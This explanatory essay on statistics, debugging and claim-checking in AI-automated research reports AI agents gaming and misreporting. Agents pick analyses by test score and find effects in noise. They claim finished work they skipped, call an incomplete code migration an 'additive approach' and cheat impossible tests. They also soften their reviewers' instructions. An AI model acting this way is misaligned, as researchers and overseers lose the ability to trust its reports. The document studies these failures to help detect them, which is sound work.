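
A score of 50% on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or about 10 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide from Anthropic, recommends publishing the standard error with every score. In this example, the standard error is the square-root term, or 5 percentage points.

A score of 60% on 100 questions has a 95% interval from 50.4% to 69.6%, which only just rules out guessing if guessing would get 50%. An exact calculation doesn't rule it out by the usual 5% standard, because a guesser has a 5.7% chance of scoring at least this far from 50%. When the conclusion depends on which method is used, the evidence is weak, and an agent that tries both can report the result it prefers.

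Now suppose the old model scored 50% on a different set of 100 questions. The uncertainties combine, so the margin on the 10-point improvement is almost 14 points. If both models answered the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so some of the noise cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the margin falls to just under 10 points. Miller calls this a free gain in precision. Adding questions also narrows the margin, but slowly. Cutting the margin on a 50% score to 2 points would take about 2,400 questions.

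The simple formula does worst on small tests and extreme scores. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 safety tests, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 3.7%, so the true failure rate could plausibly be 3%, which would be a serious problem for a model with millions of users.

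Before using any of these formulas, a researcher has to decide what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance that the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The margins above are for the wider population. A difference between two models can be reliable for the benchmark's questions but not for the wider population. And if all the questions in the sycophancy study are about trivia, both figures are weak evidence of how the model responds to a user who is wrong about their own medical symptoms.

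### A hundred questions from ten sources

These margins assume that the questions are independent. An agent that needs 100 test questions might write ten and make ten versions of each by changing the names and numbers. A model that can solve one version will probably solve most of the others, so the extra versions add little information.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems built from templates. When the problems came from 100 templates, scores varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates, with ten problems from each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. With ten templates, the usual 95% intervals were about as narrow as with 100, so they contained the true score only about half the time.

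A standard correction multiplies the margin by

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of questions per source and *ρ* measures how alike the results are within a source. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74, so with ten questions per template the factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. The 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. With the same clustering, the score of 60% would have an interval from roughly 33% to 87%. Doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

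The effect isn't always so large. On a benchmark of programming tasks taken from 12 code repositories, Qiu found a typical *ρ* of less than 0.04. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error 3 times as large on one reading test, but only 1.1 times as large on another. Researchers therefore have to estimate the correction from data, but a test built from very few sources contains too little information to estimate it well. Qiu suggests using the results of earlier models on the same benchmark.

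All of this is easy to automate if the spreadsheet has a column for the source of each question. Without that column, the program will usually treat the questions as independent, so someone has to know, or ask, how the agent wrote them.

### Error bars by default

Many researchers don't calculate error bars. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers contain any statistics. Arawjo's software, evalstats, takes a spreadsheet of results and chooses a suitable interval and test, so researchers have much less need to remember formulas. It gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

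Arawjo warns mainly about evaluations in which a language model grades the answers. Researchers often show that the model's grades mostly match people's, then run statistical tests on them as if people had given them. This produces too many false findings, and for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is almost perfect. If the model grades long answers too highly, collecting more grades will narrow the margin of error but won't remove that bias.

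The remedy is to have people grade a small sample and use it to correct the rest:

corrected score = average AI grade on all answers + average of (human grade − AI grade) on the sample.

Suppose the AI grader marks the model as giving way in 40% of 2,000 conversations. A person also grades 100 of these and marks 44% as giving way, compared with the AI grader's 38% on the same 100. Adding this six-point difference to the original 40% gives a corrected rate of 46%. Software can calculate this rate and its margin of error, but people have to choose the 100 conversations fairly and decide what counts as giving way.

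### Data that somebody has already used

Test data leaks when information from it reaches the training or the choice of method. The simplest case is a test question that also appears in the training data. Qiu describes an indirect leak in his own work. He had split the mathematics templates into two sets with no template in common, one for estimating *ρ* and one for checking the predictions. But the templates came in three levels of difficulty, all based on the same 100 original questions, and most of the originals in the first set also appeared in the second at another level. A search for duplicates would have found nothing. When Qiu split the data by original question instead, his main result hardly changed, but a secondary one got worse, partly for other reasons.

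Even without a data leak, a validation set also becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between versions of a method, because every choice adapts the method a little to that set. Suppose 20 versions each guess independently on 100 questions, with a 50% chance of getting each question right. A single version has less than a 3% chance of scoring 60% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 44%. With 100 versions, it is about 94%. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a score of 60% is mildly interesting or entirely expected unless they know how many versions the agent tried.

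One defence is to keep the test data from developers, as NIST does in an evaluation programme announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This prevents training on the test questions, though unlimited scoring would still make them a less reliable test, as it did in the weak-to-strong experiment.

### Hidden flaws in automated research

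*The More You Automate, the Less You See* looked for these problems in two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task the systems couldn't have seen before, in which a hidden rule classifies sequences of coloured shapes. To detect leaks, they secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label, so even a system that learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%.

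The AI Scientist v2 scored above the 97% ceiling in four of its 20 runs. In those runs, it had tested its method on part of the dataset or on new data of its own, and the resulting papers didn't always disclose this. It had not trained on the test data. The ceiling was a good check because it exposed a problem the researchers hadn't designed it to find.

They also tested whether the systems chose results by their test scores. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidate experiments that ranked the same way on training, validation and test data. The AI Scientist v2 picked the best one 82% of the time and never picked the worst. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test score. The system now picked that candidate 31.5% of the time and the worst candidate in training and validation 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's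 choices shifted the same way, but less.

The last experiment tested how easily a reviewer could detect such flaws. For each of four kinds of flaw, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They planted some of the flaws, particularly the less common ones. The reviewer was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions on what to look for. It classified 51% of the projects correctly when it had only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and the code.

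| Flaw | Found with the paper alone | Found with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measure | 42% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 67% | 27% |

Selective reporting means publishing the analyses that worked and leaving out the others. It was the hardest flaw to find from the paper alone, because the evidence is in the analyses the paper omits. Having the logs more than doubled the detection rate, but a third of the cases still went undetected.

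The false alarms matter more outside the experiment. If only one project in ten reported its results selectively, this reviewer would correctly flag about 7 projects in every 100 and wrongly flag about 24, and someone would have to examine all 31. The model dates from spring 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The study didn't test people, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse than the model.

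Agents don't always select flattering results. Kirgis and colleagues read all the model calls and committed code from their two research projects and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims too readily, so a reviewer can't assume that an agent's results are overstated and discount them.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

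A paper can also rest on selected results without containing an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told each agent to be rigorous but also gave it a prior belief about the answer. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and reported one. The agents' conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs, even when the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real effect of immigration.

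An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field examined 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 78% of those. Both kinds of reviewer saw only a summary of the final analysis, not the other 99 analyses. The researchers could see in the logs that the agents' results drifted apart over the ten rounds, then diverged further when each agent chose what to report.

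Agents can find something in pure noise even without a prior belief. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. A test fixed in advance would give a statistically significant result 5% of the time. The four agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Someone who ran independent tests and reported the best result would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 41 to reach 88%.

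### What can run automatically

A program can recompute every percentage and margin in a report from the raw results. It can also test whether the numbers are consistent. A score of 61.5% on 100 questions marked right or wrong is impossible, and a 95% interval that includes zero is inconsistent with a claim of significance at the 5% level. Once somebody has set up the checks, a program can also look for duplicate questions, rerun with new seeds and compare scores with a known ceiling without human attention.

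In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a Claude reviewer examine 72 statistical projects by graduate students. The AI reviewers found problems that the students' classmates and instructor had missed: code that ran without errors but calculated the wrong quantity, data loaded in reverse order, and results that didn't match the code's output.

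They also raised 271 points that all four AI reviewers missed, and 28% of these concerned statistical or scientific interpretation. One kind of error was to reject a hypothesis and then draw a positive conclusion from the same test. The AI reviewers could list only 15 points per project and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer current, so the gap may now be smaller.

None of this reveals an analysis that left no record. An automatic check can confirm that the reported test is correct, but not that it was the only one the team ran. A person has to ask what else the team tried, especially since AI reviewers have missed planted omissions of this kind.

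### Can an AI checker count the analyses?

An AI checker with a complete trace could do the counting itself, and a team could make this a standing instruction. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues' agents logged more than 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed an AI review, and the researchers could then see how unusual any reported result was among them. This cost about $100. A person reading the same logs would be slower and probably less accurate, so the counting is a good task to hand over to AI.

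But the trace covers only what the agent did. If a researcher started five agents and kept the one with the best result, that agent's trace omits the other four runs. If the researcher read a disappointing result and reworded the instructions, the choice was partly human. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude that case from their method, because they can rerun an agent but not a person.

Knowing the number of analyses is also not enough to correct the result. A hundred variations on one regression are far from equivalent to a hundred independent tests. Conversely, an agent might plot the data, notice a pattern and run only one test, but it would have run a different test if the plot had looked different. The agents in the simulations did try to correct for multiple tests, but their corrections failed because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

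Gunsilius and colleagues avoid counting altogether. They reset the agent, rerun it on random portions of the data and observe how often it chooses the same analysis. The corrected *p*-value is the reported one multiplied by

*λ* = (chance of choosing this analysis when its result looks at least this good) / (chance of choosing it at all).

If the agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when the result looks good, the correction raises a *p*-value of 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, it brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. It also showed that GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though the agent reported that it was restraining its search. The method still requires agents to describe their final analysis accurately and behave consistently, and it can require paying for a great many reruns.

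That effort makes sense for a historical survey, which nobody can repeat, but alignment researchers can usually get new data easily. In the sycophancy study, the agent can try as many analyses as it likes, as long as it then fixes the method, measure and comparison and runs the analysis once, with new seeds, on questions from new sources. The number of earlier attempts then no longer matters. A person has to make sure that the questions are new and that a disappointing result doesn't lead to a second "final" test.

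## Reading code and debugging

If the program that counts the answers is wrong, using new seeds and questions doesn't help, because the program will make the same mistake again. Researchers used to guard against this by reading the code, much of which they had written themselves. Now agents write more code than people can read, and some people have stopped trying. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". How much this matters depends on what reading the code would catch and whether a person has to do the reading.

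### Programs that finish and are wrong

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) divides bugs into crash bugs, which people notice because the program stops or hangs, and silent bugs, which let the program finish with a wrong result. Catching a silent bug automatically requires a correct result to compare against, and no single test can provide one for every program.

Bugs are especially hard to notice in machine learning, because researchers run experiments when they don't know what the result will be. Training can also hide a bug, since the network still learns something and its error still falls, though less than it should. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) lists typical cases, such as a layer that the program never uses, or a setting that makes the program confuse separate examples with successive moments in time. A researcher may well blame the resulting mediocre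 score on the idea being tested instead of the bug.

The fault can also be in software the researcher never edits. *Ekka* (2026) classifies 70 reported silent errors in the programs that run language models. In the most common type, which made up about 44% of the reports, the model's text looked normal but its benchmark scores had dropped. If a team ran its old and new models on different versions of such a program, it might mistake a difference caused by the software for an effect of training.

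Claude's training has also had a silent bug. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. They try not to reward or penalise that reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. Anthropic had already found a smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that the company should have changed its process then.

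### How to lose fifty answers

In the sycophancy study, an agent might write this program to measure how often the model abandons a correct answer:

```
graded = 0
gave_way = 0
for each of the 200 questions:
    reply = the model's reply after the user objects
    verdict = grade(reply)
    if verdict is missing:
        go on to the next question
    graded = graded + 1
    if verdict is "gave way":
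        gave_way = gave_way + 1
print gave_way / graded
```

Skipping missing verdicts keeps one failed call to the grader from stopping a long run, but it can also make a model look less sycophantic than it is. Suppose the old model gives way on 80 of 200 questions and the grader returns a verdict on every reply, so the program prints 40%. Training doesn't change how often the model gives way, but it makes the model apologise at length when it does. The program cuts off long replies, and the grader returns no verdict on 50 of them. The model gave way in 30 of the 150 replies that remain, so the program prints 20%, as if sycophancy had halved.

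Statistics won't reveal the mistake, because the gap of 20 points is about twice its margin of error and would appear again with new seeds and new questions. A person reading the program line by line might also miss it, because every line does what its author intended. But if the program also prints `graded`, anyone who expects 200 and sees 150 will know that something is wrong.

The researcher can then work out how much the missing answers could matter. If *g* of *N* replies count as giving way and *d* have no verdict, the true rate lies between

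*g* / *N* and (*g* + *d*) / *N*.

Here that is between 15% and 40%, a range that includes the possibility of no improvement. Reading a few of the 50 lost replies would show which end is closer to the true figure.

### What debugging intuition consists of

Experienced researchers often seem to sense that a result is off, largely because they expected something else. Before a run, for example, a researcher might predict that the program will grade 200 questions and that the rate will fall by perhaps five points, as it did with similar methods.

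Researchers can make some predictions with only arithmetic. They track training by the loss, which for a question with a fixed set of answers is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over *C* answers has a loss of ln *C*, or 0.69 for two answers and 2.30 for ten. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* recommends calculating this number and checking that the test loss falls below it. A loss that stays at 0.69 on a two-way question suggests that the model has learned nothing useful.

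Someone with a prediction can notice when a result doesn't fit. Someone without one will see a rate of 20% as good news, and people seldom look for bugs when they like the result. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes a student whose simple model got 100% on a difficult task. Reiter knew roughly what a simple model can do, so he told the student that the model had probably been exposed to the test data.

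Next, the researcher lists possible causes. In the sycophancy study, the training may have worked, the program may have lost some answers, or the model may now reject every objection. The researcher then looks for the easiest test that would distinguish between these causes.

| Test | Cost | If the training worked | If the program lost answers | If the model became stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
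| Count the graded replies | Seconds | 200 | Fewer than 200 | 200 |
| Try 20 questions on which the user is right | Minutes | Accepts most corrections | Accepts most corrections | Rejects most corrections |
| Train again with a new seed | Hours | Improvement again | Improvement again | Improvement again |

The test that uses the most resources can't distinguish the three causes here, because they all predict the same result. It would be the right test if the researcher suspected a lucky seed, so choosing the right test depends on listing the right causes. *Tips* similarly advises reducing uncertainty as fast as possible in experiments generally. Sending a model a few messages is often enough to show that a large training run isn't worth starting.

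### Quick checks, by eye and by program

Reiter recommends spending an hour or two looking for anything strange in samples of the data, the system's outputs and the scores. One of his doctoral students read some of the training data for a research competition, found that much of it made no sense, and didn't enter. In another case, two systems had exactly the same score, which seemed unlikely, and the cause was a bug that had corrupted the outputs before they were evaluated. When Reiter and his colleagues tried to reproduce experiments from five language-processing papers, they found bugs, misreported numbers or similar problems in all five. This is a small sample from one field, but research code is rarely tested as thoroughly as commercial code.

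A few summary numbers can serve the same purpose as a sample. If the study uses a model that reasons before answering and the average length of its reasoning is zero, someone has probably left the reasoning switched off. If the model has to use tools, the researcher should know how often it called them and how often the calls worked, because a broken tool can look like a lack of ability. With an unfamiliar formula or procedure, it helps to work through a small case by hand.

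Such checks are worth doing because they are quick, but they are easy to overdo. A researcher who plans to read twenty replies but spends the day designing an AI classifier for all ten thousand delays finding out whether the experiment makes sense. Less obvious objections can wait until the result has survived the obvious ones. Agents make it more tempting to overdo the checks, since they can build the classifier in minutes. But the researcher then depends on another program to judge the replies, and that program may have a silent bug of its own.

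Programs can automate checks whose correct result is known in advance. Gwardys's tool runs 18 of them on a small batch of examples, usually in about a second. It compares the starting loss with ln *C* and tests whether the network can memorize a single batch, which a working network nearly always can. It also replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second. If the outputs for the other examples change, the network is mixing information between examples. This check found a bug in a published image model, whose prediction for one picture depended on which other pictures it processed at the same time.

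The tool detected 78% of the bugs planted in 191 models of types not used in its development, while a program that monitors training detected 48%. But a tool that tests a model before training could catch few of the real bugs Gwardys examined: three of 28 silent bugs that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow, and three of 18 silent training errors from another collection. Most of the others were in the surrounding code that prepares data, runs the training or counts results. The program that lost fifty answers would pass all 18 of the tool's checks, because nothing is wrong with its network.

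### Bugs that AI reviewers find

AI systems can already read that surrounding code better than most people who review research. In the study of 72 statistical projects by graduate students, Lee and colleagues confirmed several serious bugs that all four versions of their AI reviewer found and the human reviewers missed.

In one project that modelled an epidemic, the number of reported cases should have depended on how many people had fallen ill since the last report, but the code used the number who were ill at the time. Someone who stayed ill for three reporting periods could therefore count as three new cases. In another project, the code used the number of infected people, instead of the number recovered, to calculate how many lost their immunity. It also added these people to one group without removing them from the other, so the total population grew. Only two of the four AI reviewers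 caught this second mistake, and one of the others proposed an incorrect fix. A plot of the total population would have exposed the mistake, because the line should have been flat.

Other bugs were as simple as the reversed data and the mismatched results, which had been typed in by hand in some projects. Some projects ran a key calculation on simulated instead of real data, which made the result meaningless.

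Extra instructions didn't always help the AI reviewers. One project compared a model with and without immigration, but the program never rebuilt the model after adding immigration, so it almost certainly compared the original model with itself. Only the reviewer without special instructions noticed this, while the three given a checklist of statistical methods missed it. This is a good reason to run at least one reviewer without a checklist.

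The comparison favors AI more than it appears to, because the human reviewers were students, about five per project, who had access to the code but typically didn't run it. To some extent, the study compares a reviewer that read the code with reviewers that didn't. But reviewers who read the code can still miss errors. In the earlier trial of an audit agent, the four reviewers who worked without AI found only one planted error between them. Journal reviewers may not open the code at all. One of the scientists who rated reviews of *Nature*-family papers for Kim and colleagues remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a fault that, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. Some of these scientists couldn't fully confirm what the AI had found in the code, and one checked a claim by asking Claude Code.

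Agents can also repair some of the bugs they find. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent plant bugs in 22 working machine learning projects, kept only changes that made the program crash or clearly lowered its score, and asked other agents to fix them. A domain expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible. Claude Opus 5.5 completely repaired 21 of the 22 projects when each had one bug, 7 when each had five, and 3 when each had ten. If each bug had independently had a 21 in 22 chance of repair, it would have completely repaired about 14 of the ten-bug projects. Its versions of the ten-bug projects still reached 92% of the original score on average, so it often restored most of the score while leaving some bugs in place.

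Agents that search for bugs without being told that any exist mostly find real ones, but these differ from the bugs that people fix. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025, then compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. About 85% of the agents' findings were valid, but even the best run found only 21% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Maintainers often learn of a bug from someone who has used the program, so this doesn't show that people would find more by reading the code. Agents reported more local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic. Cases that the program should have handled but didn't made up 18% of the maintainers' fixes and 8% of the agents' findings.

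Agents found less than 1% of the maintainers' bugs when they had to search a whole project at once, and about ten times that share when people gave them a few files at a time.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

If AI systems both write and review code, its quality might suffer without anyone noticing. The best field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double its output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes), within a year. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Comparing developers with their own earlier work and with colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI.

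Over the same period, the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%, but the share that developers later reverted did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

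This is good evidence that a company can hand over much of its routine code review without a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues claim no more than that, and they point out that reverts miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The number of reverts also rises if their share stays steady while the total number of changes grows. They estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, while all changes grew 1.8 times.

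Reverts are much less informative about research code. Developers revert a change when they learn that it has broken something. In a product, they learn this when users complain, automatic tests fail or a colleague's feature stops working. Nobody complains about the program that lost fifty answers, because it runs once and the people most likely to look at it again are the ones who hoped for the number it printed. Its revert rate would be zero, the same as a perfect program's.

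A better measure for research would be how often the conclusion changes when someone recomputes the result from the raw outputs with a separately written program. Agents make this practical. But if both programs skip missing verdicts, their results will match and hide the error, so someone should first state how many answers there should be.

### Noticing what isn't there

Agents seem weakest at debugging when nothing they can see points to a problem. In *BuggyMLE*, some bugs lowered the validation score that the agent could see, while others affected only the final predictions on hidden test data. Every model fixed fewer of the second kind. One of these bugs shifted the labels by one place, and the test score fell to 0.017 while the validation score stayed at 0.953. This can happen when a program numbers the categories correctly during validation but starts from the wrong number when it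 writes out its final predictions. An agent that relies on the validation score has no reason to look further, but someone who compares ten of the predictions with their inputs would probably see the problem at once.

*Agon* (2026) describes failures by an automated research system that worked on robotics. In one case, a trained robot controller never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was recorded as completing normally. In other experiments, videos showed grippers closing on empty air and objects floating. The system had these videos but still treated the runs as valid. Its builders think this happened because it had no internal picture of what a normal result looks like. The paper gives no failure rate, so it is hard to say how common these errors are.

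*Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues' benchmark of follow-up papers, also describes agents accepting results despite contrary evidence. One cause may be the length of the work. In *InquiTree* (2026), experimenters occasionally gave agents plausible but false results and counted how often the agents asked to redo the study. The agents were worse at spotting these results in the middle of a project than when they saw them alone and were asked if they were valid. Teams could therefore show a surprising result to an agent that hasn't followed the project, though this is only a partial remedy because the agents weren't very good at judging results even in isolation.

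*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) finds that agents often judge a result correctly, then report success anyway and hide the negative findings. A person who reads only the final report would miss the warnings in the research trace. An audit agent can look for them if someone asks it to.

Agents can also check results against an expected value. One small model that Wu and colleagues trained on buggy projects traced a chance-level validation score to a bug and fixed the bug. Chance level is easy to check against because it is the same for every project of that type. It takes more knowledge of the particular study to expect 200 graded answers, a fall of five points or a robot that touches its target.

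People sometimes supply that knowledge without being able to find the bug. In the epidemic project where new cases were confused with current ones, the students missed the error but wrote that the noise model might be "a misfit". In another project, a human reviewer wondered about a sudden spike in cases, searched the news and found that one facility had reported a backlog of about 12,000 cases at once. The AI reviewers had no internet access, so they couldn't have found the explanation, but they could have asked about the spike.

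### Dividing the work

Strong evidence supports handing syntax, boilerplate and line-by-line bug search to agents. They already do this work faster than people, and in the comparisons so far they find bugs that human reviewers miss, so a researcher who spends an afternoon looking for a misplaced index is probably wasting time. In the two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues gave to agents, the agents also debugged their own experiments and managed the computing hardware.

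The case for keeping people in the habit of predicting results is weaker, because it rests on scattered failures by systems that may soon be out of date. None of these studies compared how often experienced researchers and current agents notice the same strange results. But the habit takes little effort to keep. Before the sycophancy run, a researcher can write down the number of answers, the likely range of the score and a result that would be too good to believe. The agent can build these predictions into the program as automatic checks, so that it stops if it grades fewer than 200 replies.

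Looking at raw outputs is harder to turn into a rule, since its purpose is to catch what nobody predicted. Before reading the agent's summary of the replies, the researcher should read some chosen at random, some of the longest and shortest, and some or all of those the program left out. This requires only enough understanding of code to follow a dozen lines and ask where the missing replies went. People may not gain that understanding by supervising agents, since Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found that developers who had learned a new programming library with AI were weaker at debugging. Once the researcher asks about the missing replies, an agent can usually find the line that dropped them.

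## Judging claims, arguments and combined evidence

A study can have a fair measure, enough data and working code but still reach a conclusion that its experiment doesn't support. People often read only the conclusion. A colleague may read just the summary of an agent's report, and other agents may build on that summary without opening the research trace.

### From a result to a sentence

Suppose the agent in the sycophancy study concludes, "Our training makes language models more honest without making them less useful." Even if every number in the report is correct and an audit agent has matched each one to the trace, a checker still has to compare the wording of the conclusion with the experiment.

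| Words in the conclusion | What the agent ran | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| "our training makes" | Three training runs, compared with a one-line instruction | An effect of the training, if it clearly beat the instruction |
| "language models" | One small model | A claim about that model |
| "more honest" | 400 trivia questions on which a user objects | Better responses to objections about trivia |
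| "without making them less useful" | 200 ordinary requests | No large loss, though a drop of several points could go unnoticed |

An AI system could probably draft such a table, but deciding which row matters takes some knowledge of the subject and the reader. For a team that wants to use the method on a medical adviser, "honest" is the worst overstatement, because none of the questions resembled a worried patient's. A team that only wants to repeat the experiment on a larger model will care more about "language models".

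Negative conclusions need the same comparison, because claiming that a method doesn't work can overstate a result as badly as claiming that it does. For example, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied rejected hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked datasets.

### Unfinished work that looks finished

Agents also make the simpler claim that they did what they were asked to do. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that this was often false when he ran agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for long periods on large and difficult projects. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. In such cases, its final message typically listed many things it had done, sometimes with check marks. The missing parts tended to be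 the trickier ones, where a reader couldn't easily tell whether the agent had finished.

In another case, he told Opus 4.5 to convert a code base to a different way of running tasks. Opus wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. Opus described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which was accurate but very misleading.

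Greenblatt found that agents usually answered direct questions honestly. If he asked whether an agent had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Some agents built a dataset of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions revealed the result of one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neat sample and raised no concern. When he asked if it had noticed any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw. Asking this takes little effort, but somebody has to think of it. A request to look for problems can also mislead an agent. One of Greenblatt's agents took such a request as a hint that there was a problem and kept asking where it was, though there wasn't one.

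A second AI system can question the first one's work, with mixed results. Reviewers that read the first agent's description of its work sometimes believed it, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. They did better if he named the kind of cheating and told them not to trust existing descriptions. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes wrote instructions that led to much gentler reviews. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. A team that gives one task to several agents and keeps the report with the highest rating may therefore favor reports that overstate their results.

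This is one person's experience with models that have since been replaced, and Greenblatt says his projects are unusually likely to provoke such behaviour. In the discussion under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who tends to call current models "pretty aligned" objected to the post's mood but not to any of its specific claims. Developers' own evaluations also show the problem when a task is too hard. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites two of them, both on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

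Those tasks were impossible by design, so the rates on ordinary work should be much lower. But a research task can be impossible without anyone knowing it. A researcher who tells an agent to find a training method that reduces sycophancy without side effects may be asking for something that doesn't exist.

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and no program can test the result. These tasks include much of the alignment work that people most need to get right.

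To find what the agent left out, someone has to compare the trace with the assigned task. A researcher can number the parts of the task before the work starts. Afterwards, a fresh agent that sees the list and the trace, but not the report, can point to the work done for each part. Greenblatt's checklists helped, although agents found ways around them, and a very thorough one made Opus 4.6 waste time on unproductive steps. A short list written by the researcher also makes it harder for an agent to replace a demanding condition with an easy one unnoticed.

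### What a proof checker leaves to people

People can largely hand over the skill of checking the steps in a mathematical proof to software. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the rules. It would reject a wrong sign like the one that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts in October. Once a proof passes, nobody has to reread the steps or trust the author's description of the proof.

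But Lean checks the theorem exactly as someone typed it. According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Suppose someone types "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the typed statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If an agent submitted a one-line disproof, Lean would correctly accept it.

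Nobody would believe that this refuted Fermat, so the mistake would soon come to light. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof delivers the result everyone wanted. Suppose a team hopes to prove that its monitor flags every seriously harmful action by an AI agent, and types this statement:

for every action *x*, if harm(*x*) > 1, then the monitor flags *x*.

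A definition elsewhere in the file makes harm a probability, so no action's harm can exceed 1. The statement is therefore true of every monitor, including one that never flags anything. An agent can prove it in a few lines, and the checker will accept the proof.

Comparison with a trivial method exposes a bad measure, and it can also test a theorem. A researcher can ask whether the statement would still be true of a monitor that does nothing. Agents can run related tests, such as searching for an action that meets the condition, trying small cases or attempting to prove the opposite. An agent that hasn't seen the original claim can also translate the formal statement back into English, but a person who knows what the team meant has to compare the translation with the original. That person must also read the definitions, because the line about the monitor looks sensible on its own.

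Even if a theorem's statement is right, someone has to judge whether it applies to the real system. A theorem about a monitor that is given the exact harm of each action proves little about a real monitor that can only estimate that harm.

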